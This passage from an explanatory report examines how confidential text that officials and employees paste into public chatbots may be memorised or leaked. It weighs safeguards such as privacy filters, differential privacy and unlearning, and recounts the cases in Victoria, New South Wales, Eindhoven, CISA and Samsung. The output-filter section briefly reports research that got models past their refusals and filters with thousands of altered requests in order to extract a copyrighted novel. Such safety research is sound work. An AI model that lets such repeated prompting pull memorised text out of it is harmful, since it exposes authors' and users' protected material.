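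None of these experiments recovered a government document that an employee had pasted into a chatbot, but they don't rule it out, because the researchers were looking for other things, such as books, web pages and planted codes. Samsung engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT in 2023, which disclosed the code to OpenAI but is not evidence that the model later repeated it. To show that a model had repeated a memo, an agency would need to find a long passage in the model's output that matched the memo and had never been online. Ideally, it would also test the model on similar memos that nobody had pasted.

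### Training only with permission

A model cannot memorise text it never trained on, so leaving chats out of training is the most complete safeguard against this risk. Under an opt-in rule, a company trains only on the chats of users who have agreed. The developer loses many examples of how people use its product, but other users' material stays out of training stores like the one from which OpenAI's agents took the 53 images.

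Users mostly have to trust the company to follow the rule. A common way to check whether a text was in the training data is to measure how well the model predicts it. Morris and colleagues calculate that, for an average text and a modern model, this works no better than chance. Bordt and Pawelczyk had more success with a watermark, a pattern of random noise they added to some of the training data and could later detect in the model. But the developer has to add the noise during training, so an agency could not use this method on a company that did not cooperate.

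### Removing identifiers before training

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which the company uses to strip personal details from training data, is a small language model. It has 1.5 billion parameters and marks text in eight categories, including names, addresses and passwords, according to de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. Users can set the filter to catch more identifiers, but it then also removes more harmless text. OpenAI has released the model for anyone to download, so an agency could run it on its own computers to filter text before sending it anywhere.

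De Bourcy and colleagues present the filter as one layer of protection and do not guarantee that its output is anonymous. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text* reports that the filter works less well in languages other than English and that OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses.

Other tools for removing identifying details make basic mistakes. In the tests in *RAT-Bench* (2026), one tool missed plainly written social security and credit card numbers, and another removed an identifier in one place but left it elsewhere. Tools based on large language models were more precise, though their results depended on the model and the instructions. Even a tool that caught every identifier might not keep people anonymous, since *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes a growing body of research in which language models link anonymised records to real people.

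A policy secret may contain no identifiers. Suppose an official pastes in a memo saying that the government will close its two smallest prisons after the election and has not yet told the unions. The filter searches for text that identifies a person or unlocks an account, so this sentence would probably go into the training data unchanged. If the memo also named the minister, the filter could remove the name, but the plan would remain. A filter can often recognize a password by its form, but the prison plan is secret only because the government has not announced it.

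Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said in an email that AI models can violate privacy "far beyond what PII [personally identifiable information] filtering can detect". Bloomberg Tax quoted the email in *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*.

### Deduplication

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the data before training. It reduces the repetition that makes famous books easy to extract, and it saves the computing power needed to train on the extra copies. The main drawback is that a broad definition of "repeated" can also remove useful text that only resembles other text. A model may still repeat the remaining copy, so deduplication does little for a memo that appears only once.

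A program that removes only exact duplicates can also miss near-copies. If ten officials paste slightly different drafts of a briefing, it will keep all ten. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated an earlier experiment, their model completed 74.4% of the test passages word for word, though it had never seen them in exactly that form. Cooper and colleagues argue that research of this kind overlooks near-duplicates in the training data. If they are right, removing exact copies leaves much of the problem unsolved.

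### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Let M be the training procedure, which involves some randomness, and let S be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would repeat a certain sentence. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets and every S,

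Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, apart from a small extra allowance, δ. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. At ε = 2, the record can multiply the probability by at most e², or about 7.4, before adding δ. For example, if an attack had a one-in-a-million chance of producing the sentence from a model trained without the record, the chance with the record would be at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ. Developers usually enforce this limit by restricting how much each example can adjust the parameters and then adding random noise to the adjustments.

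Google trained *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start, keeping ε to at most 2 and δ to at most 1.1 × 10^−10. Google tested it on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, while all the ordinary Gemma models in the comparison showed some. The protection made the model much less capable, about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2, against 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size.

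Google's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it does not protect a long document as a whole. The caseworker's file would fill about 25 sequences, which raises the limit on the multiplier from e² to e^50. That limit is too high to guarantee any useful protection, though the real risk may still be low. Repeated copies weaken the guarantee in the same way, and a document could appear up to seven times in Google's training data. A developer could instead treat everything from one user as a single record, but this would require more noise or much more data.

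Developers can also apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning, which takes less computation but leaves the earlier training data unprotected. In the hospital experiment, Szep and colleagues found that this approach cut one measure of name extraction by more than 60%, more than any other method they tried. But training was unstable, and the results varied widely between runs.

### Output filters

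An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks text that matches protected material. The memorised passage stays in the model, so the filter helps only if it detects the passage every time. Filtering also adds computation to every answer and may block legitimate quotations. To filter out a confidential memo, the company would have to keep a copy or digital fingerprint of it, which could conflict with an agency's request to delete everything.

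Ahmed and colleagues tested filters and the models' training to refuse such requests together, not separately. These safeguards made extraction harder in some cases. For the Harry Potter novel, it took 5,179 altered requests before GPT-4.1 began to comply, compared with 258 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers told the companies about the problem on 9 September 2025, and three months later their method still worked on some systems. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2023 that a filter that blocks every exact copy can still let through slightly altered versions, which would usually be just as damaging if the text were a confidential memo.

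### Unlearning after the fact

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of specific text from a trained model. A company could do this reliably by training a new model without the text, but that would be extremely expensive for a single memo. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing model's parameters so that it is less likely to produce the text, at the risk of damaging its other abilities.

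Models that seem to have "unlearned" a text can still reveal information from it when asked repeatedly. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked several models about a news article on a Polish bus route whose number was changing from 666 to 669. Three models that had unlearned the article gave irrelevant answers when they always picked the most likely token. When the researchers randomly sampled 64 answers from each, all three gave the new number at least once. So did a model retrained without the article, perhaps because 669 is easy to guess from the old number, so a correct answer is not always evidence that a model remembers the article.

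In three standard sets of tests, almost all existing unlearning methods let models leak more as the number of attempts rose. Reisizadeh and colleagues also developed a method that searches for answers that leak information during unlearning and trains the model not to give them. With this method, the model leaked almost nothing in 128 attempts on one set of tests. On news articles, the method beat others in most comparisons but did not eliminate leaks.

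The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that most unlearning methods involve trade-offs between practicality, completeness and robustness. In another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find that tests on a model cannot establish that information is gone from everything connected to the model, such as stored memories and searchable documents, or that it will not return after later updates.

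An agency that wanted a company to make its model unlearn a memo would have to identify the text, which could mean sending it to the company again. The company would then have to find the copies in its training data, or its next model might learn the memo again. OpenAI's training copies no longer carry account details, so OpenAI would have to search by the memo's wording, and its filter might already have removed the names that would make the memo easiest to find.

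## Residents' personal data uploaded in Victoria, New South Wales and Eindhoven

Government employees in Victoria, New South Wales and the Dutch city of Eindhoven gave residents' personal data to public AI tools. Victoria's child protection service found out in 2023 because a lawyer noticed strange wording in a court report. In 2025, New South Wales's disaster recovery agency and Eindhoven found uploads by checking their own computer systems. An agency can ask an AI company to delete a file only if it knows that an employee uploaded it. Nobody has produced evidence that an outsider obtained any of the residents' data.

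### Victoria: a court report drafted with ChatGPT

The Victorian case concerned a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which runs the state's child protection service, had obtained interim Children's Court orders removing the child from the parents' care. It was now seeking a long-term order, and a child protection worker had to write a report for the court on the family, the risks to the child and the parents' ability to look after the child. The court uses these reports to decide whether a child can live at home.

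The worker drafted the report with ChatGPT around September 2023. OVIC, the state's privacy regulator, published a full account a year later. The worker told the department that ChatGPT saved time and made the work look more professional, for instance by turning dot points into paragraphs. The worker had also used it for case notes, letters to clients and two other court reports.

The worker denied entering personal data, saying they had first removed names and identifying details. Neither the department nor OVIC could check this, but OVIC concluded that the worker had more likely than not entered names. The passages that looked machine-written contained many names. Removing every name and then putting them back would have used up the time the worker wanted to save, and someone that careful would probably have caught the obvious mistakes in the text. Members of the worker's team also said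 the worker had shown colleagues how to use ChatGPT by typing in clients' names. The team's account is the strongest evidence, since the rest is inference, but it concerns other occasions.

The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's legal officers read it and suspected that ChatGPT had been used, because the language was unusual and the risk assessment was weak. The report described how the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes, but later listed the same doll among the parents' strengths, as evidence that they provided "age-appropriate toys". It also contained American spellings and some sentences that made no sense. The department arranged with the court to withdraw the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. It reported the incident to OVIC in December 2023.

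OVIC assessed the disclosure to OpenAI and the mistake about the doll under separate rules. The disclosure fell under Information Privacy Principle 4.1, on security, and the mistake under Principle 3.1, which requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to keep the personal information it uses accurate, complete and up to date. OVIC found that the department had seriously breached both. It treats text that ChatGPT generates about a person as personal information that the department has newly collected, so the finding on accuracy did not depend on what the worker had typed. Even if the worker had removed every name, the department would still have given the court inaccurate statements about a child.

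An approved AI service could have prevented the disclosure, but its model could still have written the same mistaken sentence about toys. Someone who asks consumer ChatGPT only to correct a report's spelling may make an unauthorised disclosure even if the result is accurate.

The legal officer caught the disclosure only because ChatGPT had also written something absurd about a doll. A competent draft might have gone through the court unnoticed, even though OpenAI would have received the same personal data. OVIC attributed the error to language models' inability to reason or understand context. That is a poor description of the models of late 2026, though OVIC acknowledged at the time that better models might change the risks. Better models should make fewer mistakes like this one, which will leave lawyers with fewer clues that someone has disclosed personal data.

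### Why general privacy training was not enough

The department pointed to safeguards it had before the incident: an acceptable-use policy for technology, online courses on privacy, security and human rights, a code of conduct and a statement of values. In May 2023 it had also held three sessions for managers and leaders that mentioned the risks of generative AI, and they were supposed to discuss those risks with their teams. But it had no rule on when staff could use a chatbot, and it did not block any chatbots, although it could block websites.

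OVIC judged these safeguards "far from sufficient". Staff could not be expected to work out from general material whether they were allowed to use a new kind of tool or how to use it properly. The sessions in May had reached only managers and leaders, and OVIC found no attempt to teach other staff how chatbots work. The law requires "reasonable steps", and what is reasonable depends on the information. Child protection files are among the most sensitive that any government holds, and by September 2023 the department should have known about the risks.

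The department replied that the worker had broken several provisions of the acceptable-use policy. That is partly fair, because the worker claimed to have removed names, which suggests they knew, at least by the time of the interview, that names should be left out. More privacy training might not have helped. Training on chatbots could have warned the worker, and the manager who signed the report, that fluent text may contradict the facts of the case.

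The department issued guidance on generative AI on 25 October 2023, probably a few weeks after the worker wrote the report. It told staff to assume that anything they entered could become public, and not to enter any client or case information. OVIC found the content broadly suitable but thought the department had weakened it by also telling staff to weigh the risks and benefits for themselves. The guidance had no real examples of good or bad use.

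Two lunchtime talks drew 550 and 500 staff. The first was mostly about phishing and covered the risks and limitations of AI in a single bullet point. The second was about how hackers use AI, though it also went through the department's "dos and don'ts" and an example of someone wrongly entering personal information. OVIC concluded that policy and guidance alone could not manage the risks in child protection, and ordered the department to block child protection staff from using a list of AI tools.

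### The 100 cases and the 900 visitors

The worker admitted to using ChatGPT regularly for about a month. Colleagues said the team had known about it for three or four months, possibly longer, but none admitted to using it themselves. The team therefore knew well before anyone responsible for privacy did.

Senior child protection staff then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over 12 months. They found signs of ChatGPT use in 100 of them, including overly positive descriptions, unusual terms, inaccurate information and American spelling. One passage praised a parent's "unwavering dedication to the child's wellbeing".

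The figure of 100 is for suspected uses of ChatGPT. The unit had broader problems with the quality of its work, and the reviewers often could not tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor practice. Sometimes two reviewers reached different conclusions about the same case. The true number could be lower if some employees wrote the suspect passages themselves, or higher if others edited ChatGPT's text well enough to hide its origin. Running the same review on files from before ChatGPT's release would have shown how often the reviewers wrongly suspected its use.

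OVIC looked at nine of the 100 cases. It thought staff had used ChatGPT for documents other than the court report, and had probably entered personal information for those too. It agreed with the reviewers that none of the nine cases harmed the assessment of risk as much as the report about the doll.

The department also searched its internet logs for July to December 2023 and found that nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of a workforce of about 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT website on a work device. The count includes everyone who visited the site, whether they looked once or pasted in case notes every day, but leaves out anyone who used only a personal phone.

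In April 2024 the department's chief information officer emailed those employees to ask what they had used ChatGPT for. Ten replied, and reported uses including translation, explanations, essay writing and a small program for the email software Outlook. The email had asked for examples of "constructive and safe use", so employees who had misused ChatGPT had little reason to reply. OVIC concluded that the department did not know how its staff were using ChatGPT.

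### The department's reply and the harm to the family

On 18 September 2024, Peta McCannon, the department's secretary, accepted that the department had breached both principles and promised to carry out the regulator's orders. McCannon also agreed that staff who fail to check a model's answers put accuracy at risk, even when they use a secure and approved service.

In the reply, McCannon also argued that nobody could definitively confirm that the worker had entered personal information. That is true, but OVIC had claimed only that it was more likely than not. McCannon also wrote that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC answered that it had found the opposite. A report to the Children's Court is plainly sensitive work.

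McCannon called the case "an isolated incident" and said that use of generative AI was "not prolific". But the worker admitted using it for two more court reports, so the case was not isolated even for this one person. The department's own figures make McCannon's claims hard to accept but do not refute them, because the 100 cases are only suspected and the 900 employees are only known to have visited a website.

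The mistakes in the report did not change what the court or the child protection service decided about the child, but they could have, because the report made the parents look safer than they were. The only harm OVIC established was the distress of the mother, father and carer, who described feeling anxious or overwhelmed when they heard that their information had gone to OpenAI.

### New South Wales: a spreadsheet of flood victims

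After severe floods in 2022, the state and federal governments set up a $920 million programme to buy back, rebuild or strengthen homes in flood-prone parts of New South Wales. The NSW Reconstruction Authority collected the applications. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker uploaded to ChatGPT a spreadsheet with 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows of information about applicants in the Northern Rivers region.

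The authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* page lists the data involved as names, contact details, addresses, dates of birth, health information and "limited financial commentary". Kristie Clarke, an executive director of the authority, told Mumford (2025), in *Data breach analyses reveals no shared files*, that applicants could ask for special consideration because of exceptional circumstances, and that some had sent in details of past illnesses and disabilities to support their case. The spreadsheet could include staff notes about these. It contained no bank details and no driver's licence, passport, tax or Medicare numbers.

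The authority did not give a reason for the upload in its notices. The person who uploaded the 12,000 rows of case notes may well have wanted the chatbot to sort or summarise them, but this is a guess.

The worker had downloaded the file from Salesforce, a commercial database service that the authority used for the programme, then uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account. Clarke told a parliamentary hearing that this broke the state government's IT policies (Butcher, 2026, *New details emerge on RA data breach*). The authority therefore had a rule against the upload, whereas the Victorian department had none for chatbots. The authority also had a monitoring system, which detected the file. But a temporary worker could download thousands of records from the database at once, and nothing blocked the upload to OpenAI.

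The authority later restricted downloads from Salesforce and introduced controls to stop staff uploading personal information to AI tools. The download limits may matter more, because an employee who cannot extract 12,000 rows cannot upload them to ChatGPT, send them to a private email address or lose them on a memory stick.

### Nearly seven months to tell the applicants

| Date | What happened | Days after 15 March 2025 |
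|---|---|---|
| 12–15 March 2025 | The worker uploads the spreadsheet | 0 |
| 7 July 2025 | The authority's minister learns of the breach | 114 |
| 6 October 2025 | The authority tells the public that up to 3,000 people may be affected | 205 |
| By 14 October 2025 | The authority confirms 2,031 people | 213 |
| 27 February 2026 | The minister answers questions in parliament | 349 |
| 26 March 2026 | The authority publishes an entry in its breach register | 376 |

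The authority has not said when its monitoring system detected the file. When Information Age, an Australian technology news site, asked when the authority first knew, a spokesperson pointed to an existing statement that did not say. The date matters to any agency thinking of buying similar software, because the system may have found the file within hours, with the news then taking months to reach the minister, or it may have found the file only in July.

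Clarke gave several reasons for the time it took after that. The file was in a personal account, so the NSW Reconstruction Authority had to ask the worker for it. The worker at first supplied the wrong files, and the authority made several more requests before it got the right one. It then hired forensic specialists to work out what the file contained. In its first public notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the authority said it had wanted all the information it needed to notify every affected person correctly.

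These reasons explain why the authority had no exact list of names, but not why it gave applicants no general warning in the meantime. When it went public, it still had no exact list and said only that up to 3,000 people might be affected. It could have published a similar warning in July. The spreadsheet also came from the authority's own database, so with a detailed log of the download, it might not have had to wait for the worker.

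Janelle Saffin, the minister responsible for the authority, was also the local member of parliament for many of the flood victims. The news came out on a public holiday in the state, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. Saffin apologised that day in a statement, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025), and asked for an expert review that would cover the speed of the response. She later told the hearing (held on 27 February 2026, according to the timetable in NSW Parliament's *Budget Estimates*), "For me, it wasn't satisfactory that it took that long".

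The review found that the authority needed clearer decision-making, policies that tell staff what to do, and more regular data security checks. Unclear decision-making may explain part of the delay, though the authority does not say so in its summary. The authority later introduced its own data breach policy, set up a dedicated privacy function, and added guidance on AI to its privacy plan.

The number of people affected fell from 3,000 to 2,031 because the first figure was an upper limit from an unfinished analysis and the second came from the completed one. Neither number matches the row count, because each row was a record rather than a person. Clarke described the rows as mostly case notes and applicants' details, so one household's application could have filled several. Saffin told the hearing that the authority had to sort through about 10,000 records to find the 2,031 people.

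### The reported injunction

Daily Security Review's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program Breach Exposes Personal Data of 2,031 Residents* claims that the authority also won an injunction from the NSW Supreme Court barring unauthorised people from viewing or publishing the data if it appeared online. The authority did not mention an injunction in its public notices or breach register, nor did Saffin in the October statement.

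The court made orders of this kind in 2025, after hackers stole data from the University of Notre Dame Australia and the airline Qantas. *Using injunctions after a cyber attack* (Neil, Golinelli and Paxton-Hall, 2025), written for the law firm Clayton Utz, describes both cases but does not mention the authority. The article is short and is not presented as a complete list, so the omission is only weak evidence against the injunction. Daily Security Review also refers to "stolen data", although nobody had stolen the spreadsheet, and may have confused this breach with a hacking case. The injunction remains unconfirmed, and an order like the one Daily Security Review describes would not have affected OpenAI's copy.

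### How much harm the upload did

The authority says it has no evidence that an outsider has seen the spreadsheet, and it considers the risk of misuse low. By October 2025, Cyber Security NSW, the state's security agency, had been searching the internet and the dark web for some months. This search could find a copy that someone had posted or offered for sale, but it could not show whether OpenAI staff had read the file or whether the company had selected it for training.

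Mandy Turner, who teaches cyber criminology at the University of Queensland, told Information Age that a criminal with the data could pose as the authority and trick flood victims into making payments. The caller would be convincing because they would know about the victim's application. Nobody has reported such a fraud. Jon Robertson, who founded the security company Tarian Cyber, thought the risk of identity theft was fairly low and worried more that the data had gone to ChatGPT without the applicants' consent.

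The NSW Reconstruction Authority's entry in its public breach register fits poorly with other statements about the breach. State law reserves the register for breaches likely to cause serious harm, but the authority calls the risk of misuse low. An agency uses the register when it cannot practicably notify everyone directly, but Saffin had told parliament a month earlier that "everyone was contacted". Perhaps some letters and emails never reached their intended recipients. The authority listed the length of time the information was available as "Ongoing" without explaining why, though the word is accurate for a file that an agency cannot retrieve.

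### Eindhoven: a month of uploads

The uploads in Victoria and New South Wales that led to investigations each involved one worker. In Eindhoven, a check of the city's outgoing internet traffic found enough uploads to suggest that many workers were involved. The uploads included youth-care files, which the city holds because Dutch municipalities are responsible for helping children and families in difficulty. Lintermans reports in *Privacy and LLMs* that the city announced that many files containing personal data about residents and city employees had gone to public AI websites.

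Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, blames ignorance and convenience, and rules out malice. This is an outside lawyer's opinion, not based on interviews with the employees, but it is consistent with what the Victorian worker said about saving time.

The Dutch data protection authority had already placed Eindhoven under closer supervision on 1 March 2023. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported at the time that the authority suspected the city of reporting data breaches late or not at all, skipping compulsory privacy assessments and keeping residents' data too long. The city's improvement plan had not satisfied the authority. The supervision was still in force in October 2024, when the authority wrote to the city about its progress (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht*, 2024). Data breaches were one of the five areas it was tracking.

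The city also had written privacy rules. Gemeente Eindhoven (2025) published a version in its official gazette on 26 September 2025. It defined employees broadly enough to include agency workers and trainees, so it would have covered a temporary worker like the one in New South Wales. The check of outgoing traffic covered 23 September to 23 October, so staff were uploading files to public AI tools around the time the city published these rules.

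Reports put the number of files uploaded in that period at 2,368, or about 100 per working day. Later accounts mention "more than 1,000 documents", which is consistent with that figure. The lower number may be a loose rounding, or it may cover only documents that the city found to contain personal data after it had set aside duplicates and harmless files. The higher number better describes the scale of the uploads because it refers to a definite period, but it counts all uploaded files, not only confidential ones.

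Neither figure is the number of people affected. A file might be one person's résumé or an entire waiting list, and the one spreadsheet uploaded in New South Wales contained information on 2,031 people. The number of residents whose data Eindhoven exposed could therefore be far lower or far higher than the number of files it uploaded.

Eindhoven reported the breach to the Dutch authority on 23 October 2025, the last day of the period it had checked. For the files it counted, that was faster than New South Wales. But ChatGPT had been available for almost three years, so employees may have been uploading files for much of that time, and the one-month check cannot show how many files they uploaded in total. The public heard about the breach later, and Westhoeve still described it as recent in early February 2026.

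No public account identifies a resident who suffered fraud, exposure or a wrong decision because of the uploads. Westhoeve describes their scope and impact as unclear. Eindhoven has asked for the files to be deleted.

Eindhoven's check was the most useful of the three detection methods because it found files that nobody had complained about or misused. The Victorian department's logs recorded only visits to a website, and the monitoring in New South Wales found a file whose contents the authority then had to get from the worker. But a count of uploaded files leaves out text that employees typed or pasted into the chat, as the Victorian worker may have done with the notes for the court.

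## Official and company documents uploaded at CISA, Samsung and elsewhere

Officials and engineers have also given chatbots their organisations' own documents, such as contracts, source code and meeting notes. Breach notification laws cover personal data, so an organisation usually has no duty to tell the public when it discloses only its own documents. Journalists revealed most of these cases, often citing anonymous sources.

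### CISA: an exception for the acting director

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), helps defend federal networks against hackers. Madhu Gottumukkala, previously South Dakota's chief information officer, became its acting director in May 2025. On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025. The article relies on four DHS officials, who spoke anonymously for fear of retribution. The AI Incident Database reproduces the full article in *CISA Acting Director Reportedly Uploaded Sensitive Government Documents to Public ChatGPT Instance* (2026).

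Three of the officials said that soon after Gottumukkala arrived at CISA, he asked the chief information officer's office for permission to use ChatGPT. DHS was blocking the app for other employees at the time. One official said Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" and then abused the permission.

All four said that none of the files were classified, but they included contracting documents marked "for official use only". Such documents can show which security products an agency is buying, what it pays for them and where it depends on outside help. Nobody has published a list of the files, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they would be to a hacker or a rival bidder.

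CISA's sensors flagged the uploads in August 2025, according to the four officials, one of whom said there were several warnings in the first week of that month. The sensors are meant to stop theft and accidental disclosure. If the officials are right that the documents reached ChatGPT, at least some of the alerts either did not block the upload or came too late to stop it.

Senior DHS officials then reviewed the uploads with Gottumukkala to assess the possible harm. One source said the department's acting general counsel took part, and another said its chief information officer did. Gottumukkala also met CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel to discuss how to handle "for official use only" material. Politico could not find out the outcome of the review.

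### What CISA said

Marci McCarthy, CISA's director of public affairs, told Politico that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place", and that the use was "short-term and limited". McCarthy said some other employees had also received temporary exceptions, and that CISA still blocked ChatGPT for everyone else. By McCarthy's account, Gottumukkala last used it in mid-July 2025, at least two weeks before the alerts the officials described.

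The dates may differ because the sensors recorded uploads in July that nobody examined until August, or because the officials misremembered them. Gottumukkala may also have kept using ChatGPT after the exception ended. McCarthy's statement that he "last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under an authorized temporary exception" may mean only that his authorised use ended then. The sensors' logs would probably settle the question, but CISA has not released them.

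The two accounts conflict less on the uploads. In the statements Politico quoted, McCarthy did not deny that Gottumukkala had uploaded "for official use only" papers. An exception to a network block lets an employee open ChatGPT, but the rules about sharing restricted information still apply to each document. McCarthy did not explain what the "DHS controls" were. They could have been the sensors that raised the alerts, a written condition that Gottumukkala ignored, or something else.

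Four officials who agree on the main facts are a stronger source than one, and CISA confirmed the permission. But the officials may have had reasons to want Gottumukkala gone. At least six career employees had gone on leave in the summer of 2025 after he failed a counterintelligence polygraph, a test that DHS called "unsanctioned". In January 2026, a week before the article appeared, he tried to remove Costello. These conflicts might have affected which details the officials shared, but they give little reason to think the officials invented the uploads.

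Politico also wrote that OpenAI could use the material to help answer other people's prompts, which is possible but unlikely for a document that one person uploaded once. Nobody has shown that an outsider obtained any of the files.

### Senator Grassley's questions

On 5 February 2026, Senator Charles Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions and asked for answers by 19 February. He asked whether Politico's allegations were accurate, why Gottumukkala had needed the public version of ChatGPT, and what guidance he had received. Grassley also requested records of both the permitted and actual scope of the use, every uploaded document, and an unredacted copy of the DHS review.

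Another question was whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the documents. This mattered more than usual in the summer of 2025, because the court order in the New York Times case then barred OpenAI from deleting most consumer chats.

No reply to Grassley has become public. On 11 June, Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA's new acting director about a different leak and referred to the earlier "allegations" that Gottumukkala "may have exposed" sensitive information. He didn't mention a reply, which suggests that he never got a useful one, but only weakly, because the letter was about something else.

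DHS policy requires security officials to investigate exposures of "for official use only" material and decide whether discipline is appropriate. One of Politico's sources said the penalty could range from retraining or a formal warning to the loss of a security clearance. DHS has not announced any penalty for Gottumukkala.

In late February 2026, DHS moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation. A senior DHS official praised his "remarkable job in a thankless task", according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) lists the ChatGPT uploads among several unflattering stories about him, but no official has said they were the reason for the move. Nextgov/FCW's *DHS drops investigation into former acting CISA chief's failed polygraph exam* (2026) reports that the department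 later closed an investigation connected with his time at CISA. That investigation concerned the polygraph exam, so closing it did not clear him over the ChatGPT uploads.

### The passwords on GitHub

The leak that prompted Grassley's June letter was more dangerous and did not involve a chatbot. On 18 May 2026, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that a contractor's employee had kept CISA passwords and cloud access keys in a public folder named "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. At least two security companies warned the agency, and the account went offline soon afterwards, but some of the keys reportedly worked for another 48 hours. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

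Anyone on the internet could have opened the GitHub folder and tried the keys. The documents Gottumukkala uploaded to ChatGPT went to one company, OpenAI, and a stranger could have obtained them only after a further failure. But because the GitHub folder was public, security companies were able to find it. Outside researchers can't search OpenAI's stored chats for government papers, so the agency has to rely on its own monitoring to detect such uploads.

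### Samsung: source code and a meeting

Samsung Electronics became the standard corporate example in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The magazine Economist Korea reported that employees in Samsung's semiconductor division had disclosed internal information less than 20 days after the division began letting them use the chatbot. *Concerns turned into reality* (Dissent, 2023) includes a machine translation of the report, which describes programs for measuring factory equipment and for analysing yield and defects. Yield is the share of a factory's chips that are usable, which is valuable information for a chipmaker's competitors.

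Tom's Hardware counted three incidents in those 20 days. In one, an employee submitted the source code of a proprietary program to get help with errors. Fortune (2023) described the program as a faulty database, and reported that another employee had shared an entire meeting to have ChatGPT write the minutes. These were ordinary work requests, and the chatbot could do little with them without the code or the discussion.

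The chip division first responded by limiting each prompt to 1,024 bytes, which is about 170 words of English or roughly 340 Korean characters in the usual encoding. This would stop someone from pasting in a whole program or transcript at once, but an employee could still send a longer file in pieces, or enter a password, a yield figure or the most important ten lines of the code.

Samsung's better-known ban came a few weeks later, in a memo to its Device Experience (DX) division, which makes phones and home appliances. According to the Korean business news site KED Global, DX employees could no longer use ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets and phones at work. Outside work, they could not enter company information or personal information related to their jobs. The chip division, where the reported leaks had happened, did not ban the tools entirely.

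Samsung's reasons are unusually well documented for a company because Bloomberg News obtained the memo. According to Bloomberg's story, also published in the Taipei Times (2023), Samsung worried that chatbot companies stored the data on outside servers, where it was hard to retrieve and delete, and that other users might eventually see it. In a staff survey that April, 65% of respondents said such tools were a security risk. Samsung also wrote in the memo that engineers had leaked source code earlier in April. Bloomberg could not establish what the leaked information contained, so this could be one of the incidents Economist Korea had described or a fourth one.

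Samsung employees who broke the rules could lose their jobs. The company told Fortune that the ban was temporary. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reported that Samsung had confirmed the memo and was said to be building its own tools for translation, summaries and programming.

### Did anyone else see Samsung's code?

Some early coverage went well beyond the evidence. eeNews Europe wrote that because ChatGPT had stored the meeting, it "was able to divulge the material to anyone who asked". The article gave no example of this happening, and storing a conversation does not by itself let other users retrieve it.

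Samsung still had good reason to worry, because ChatGPT's settings had no switch for excluding chats from training until 25 April 2023, after the reported leaks. Chats could also reach strangers in ways unrelated to training. On 20 March, a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, though nobody has connected Samsung's text with that fault.

In January 2023, an Amazon lawyer told employees not to give ChatGPT confidential information and said that some of ChatGPT's answers already closely matched existing Amazon material, according to internal messages obtained by Business Insider. The warning was sensible, but the resemblance is poor evidence of a leak. ChatGPT had been public for less than two months, and most of its training data dated from 2021 or earlier, so the model was unlikely to have learned the material from employees' chats. It may have learned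 from public pages about Amazon, or generated a plausible answer that happened to match.

### Samsung's return to ChatGPT

Samsung once banned ChatGPT but now provides it to employees under a company contract. Its DX division officially allowed ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude from 12 June 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). Samsung had previously relied on its own AI models and services. It chose the three tools after a pilot with 2,500 employees (Kim, 2026, *Samsung Electronics rolls out external generative AI tools companywide*).

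Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced a larger deployment to all Samsung Electronics employees in South Korea, including those in the chip division, and all DX employees worldwide. They get ChatGPT Enterprise (the business version) and the coding tool Codex. Engineers can therefore ask an OpenAI model for help with faulty code again, much as the engineers did in 2023.

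The contract can rule out training on Samsung's chats, but it deals less well with other worries in the 2023 memo, because the code still goes to an outside supplier's servers and Samsung depends on the supplier to delete it. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"* describes the company as still developing detailed policies on how employees in different job roles could use the tools.

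### An immigration agent's report

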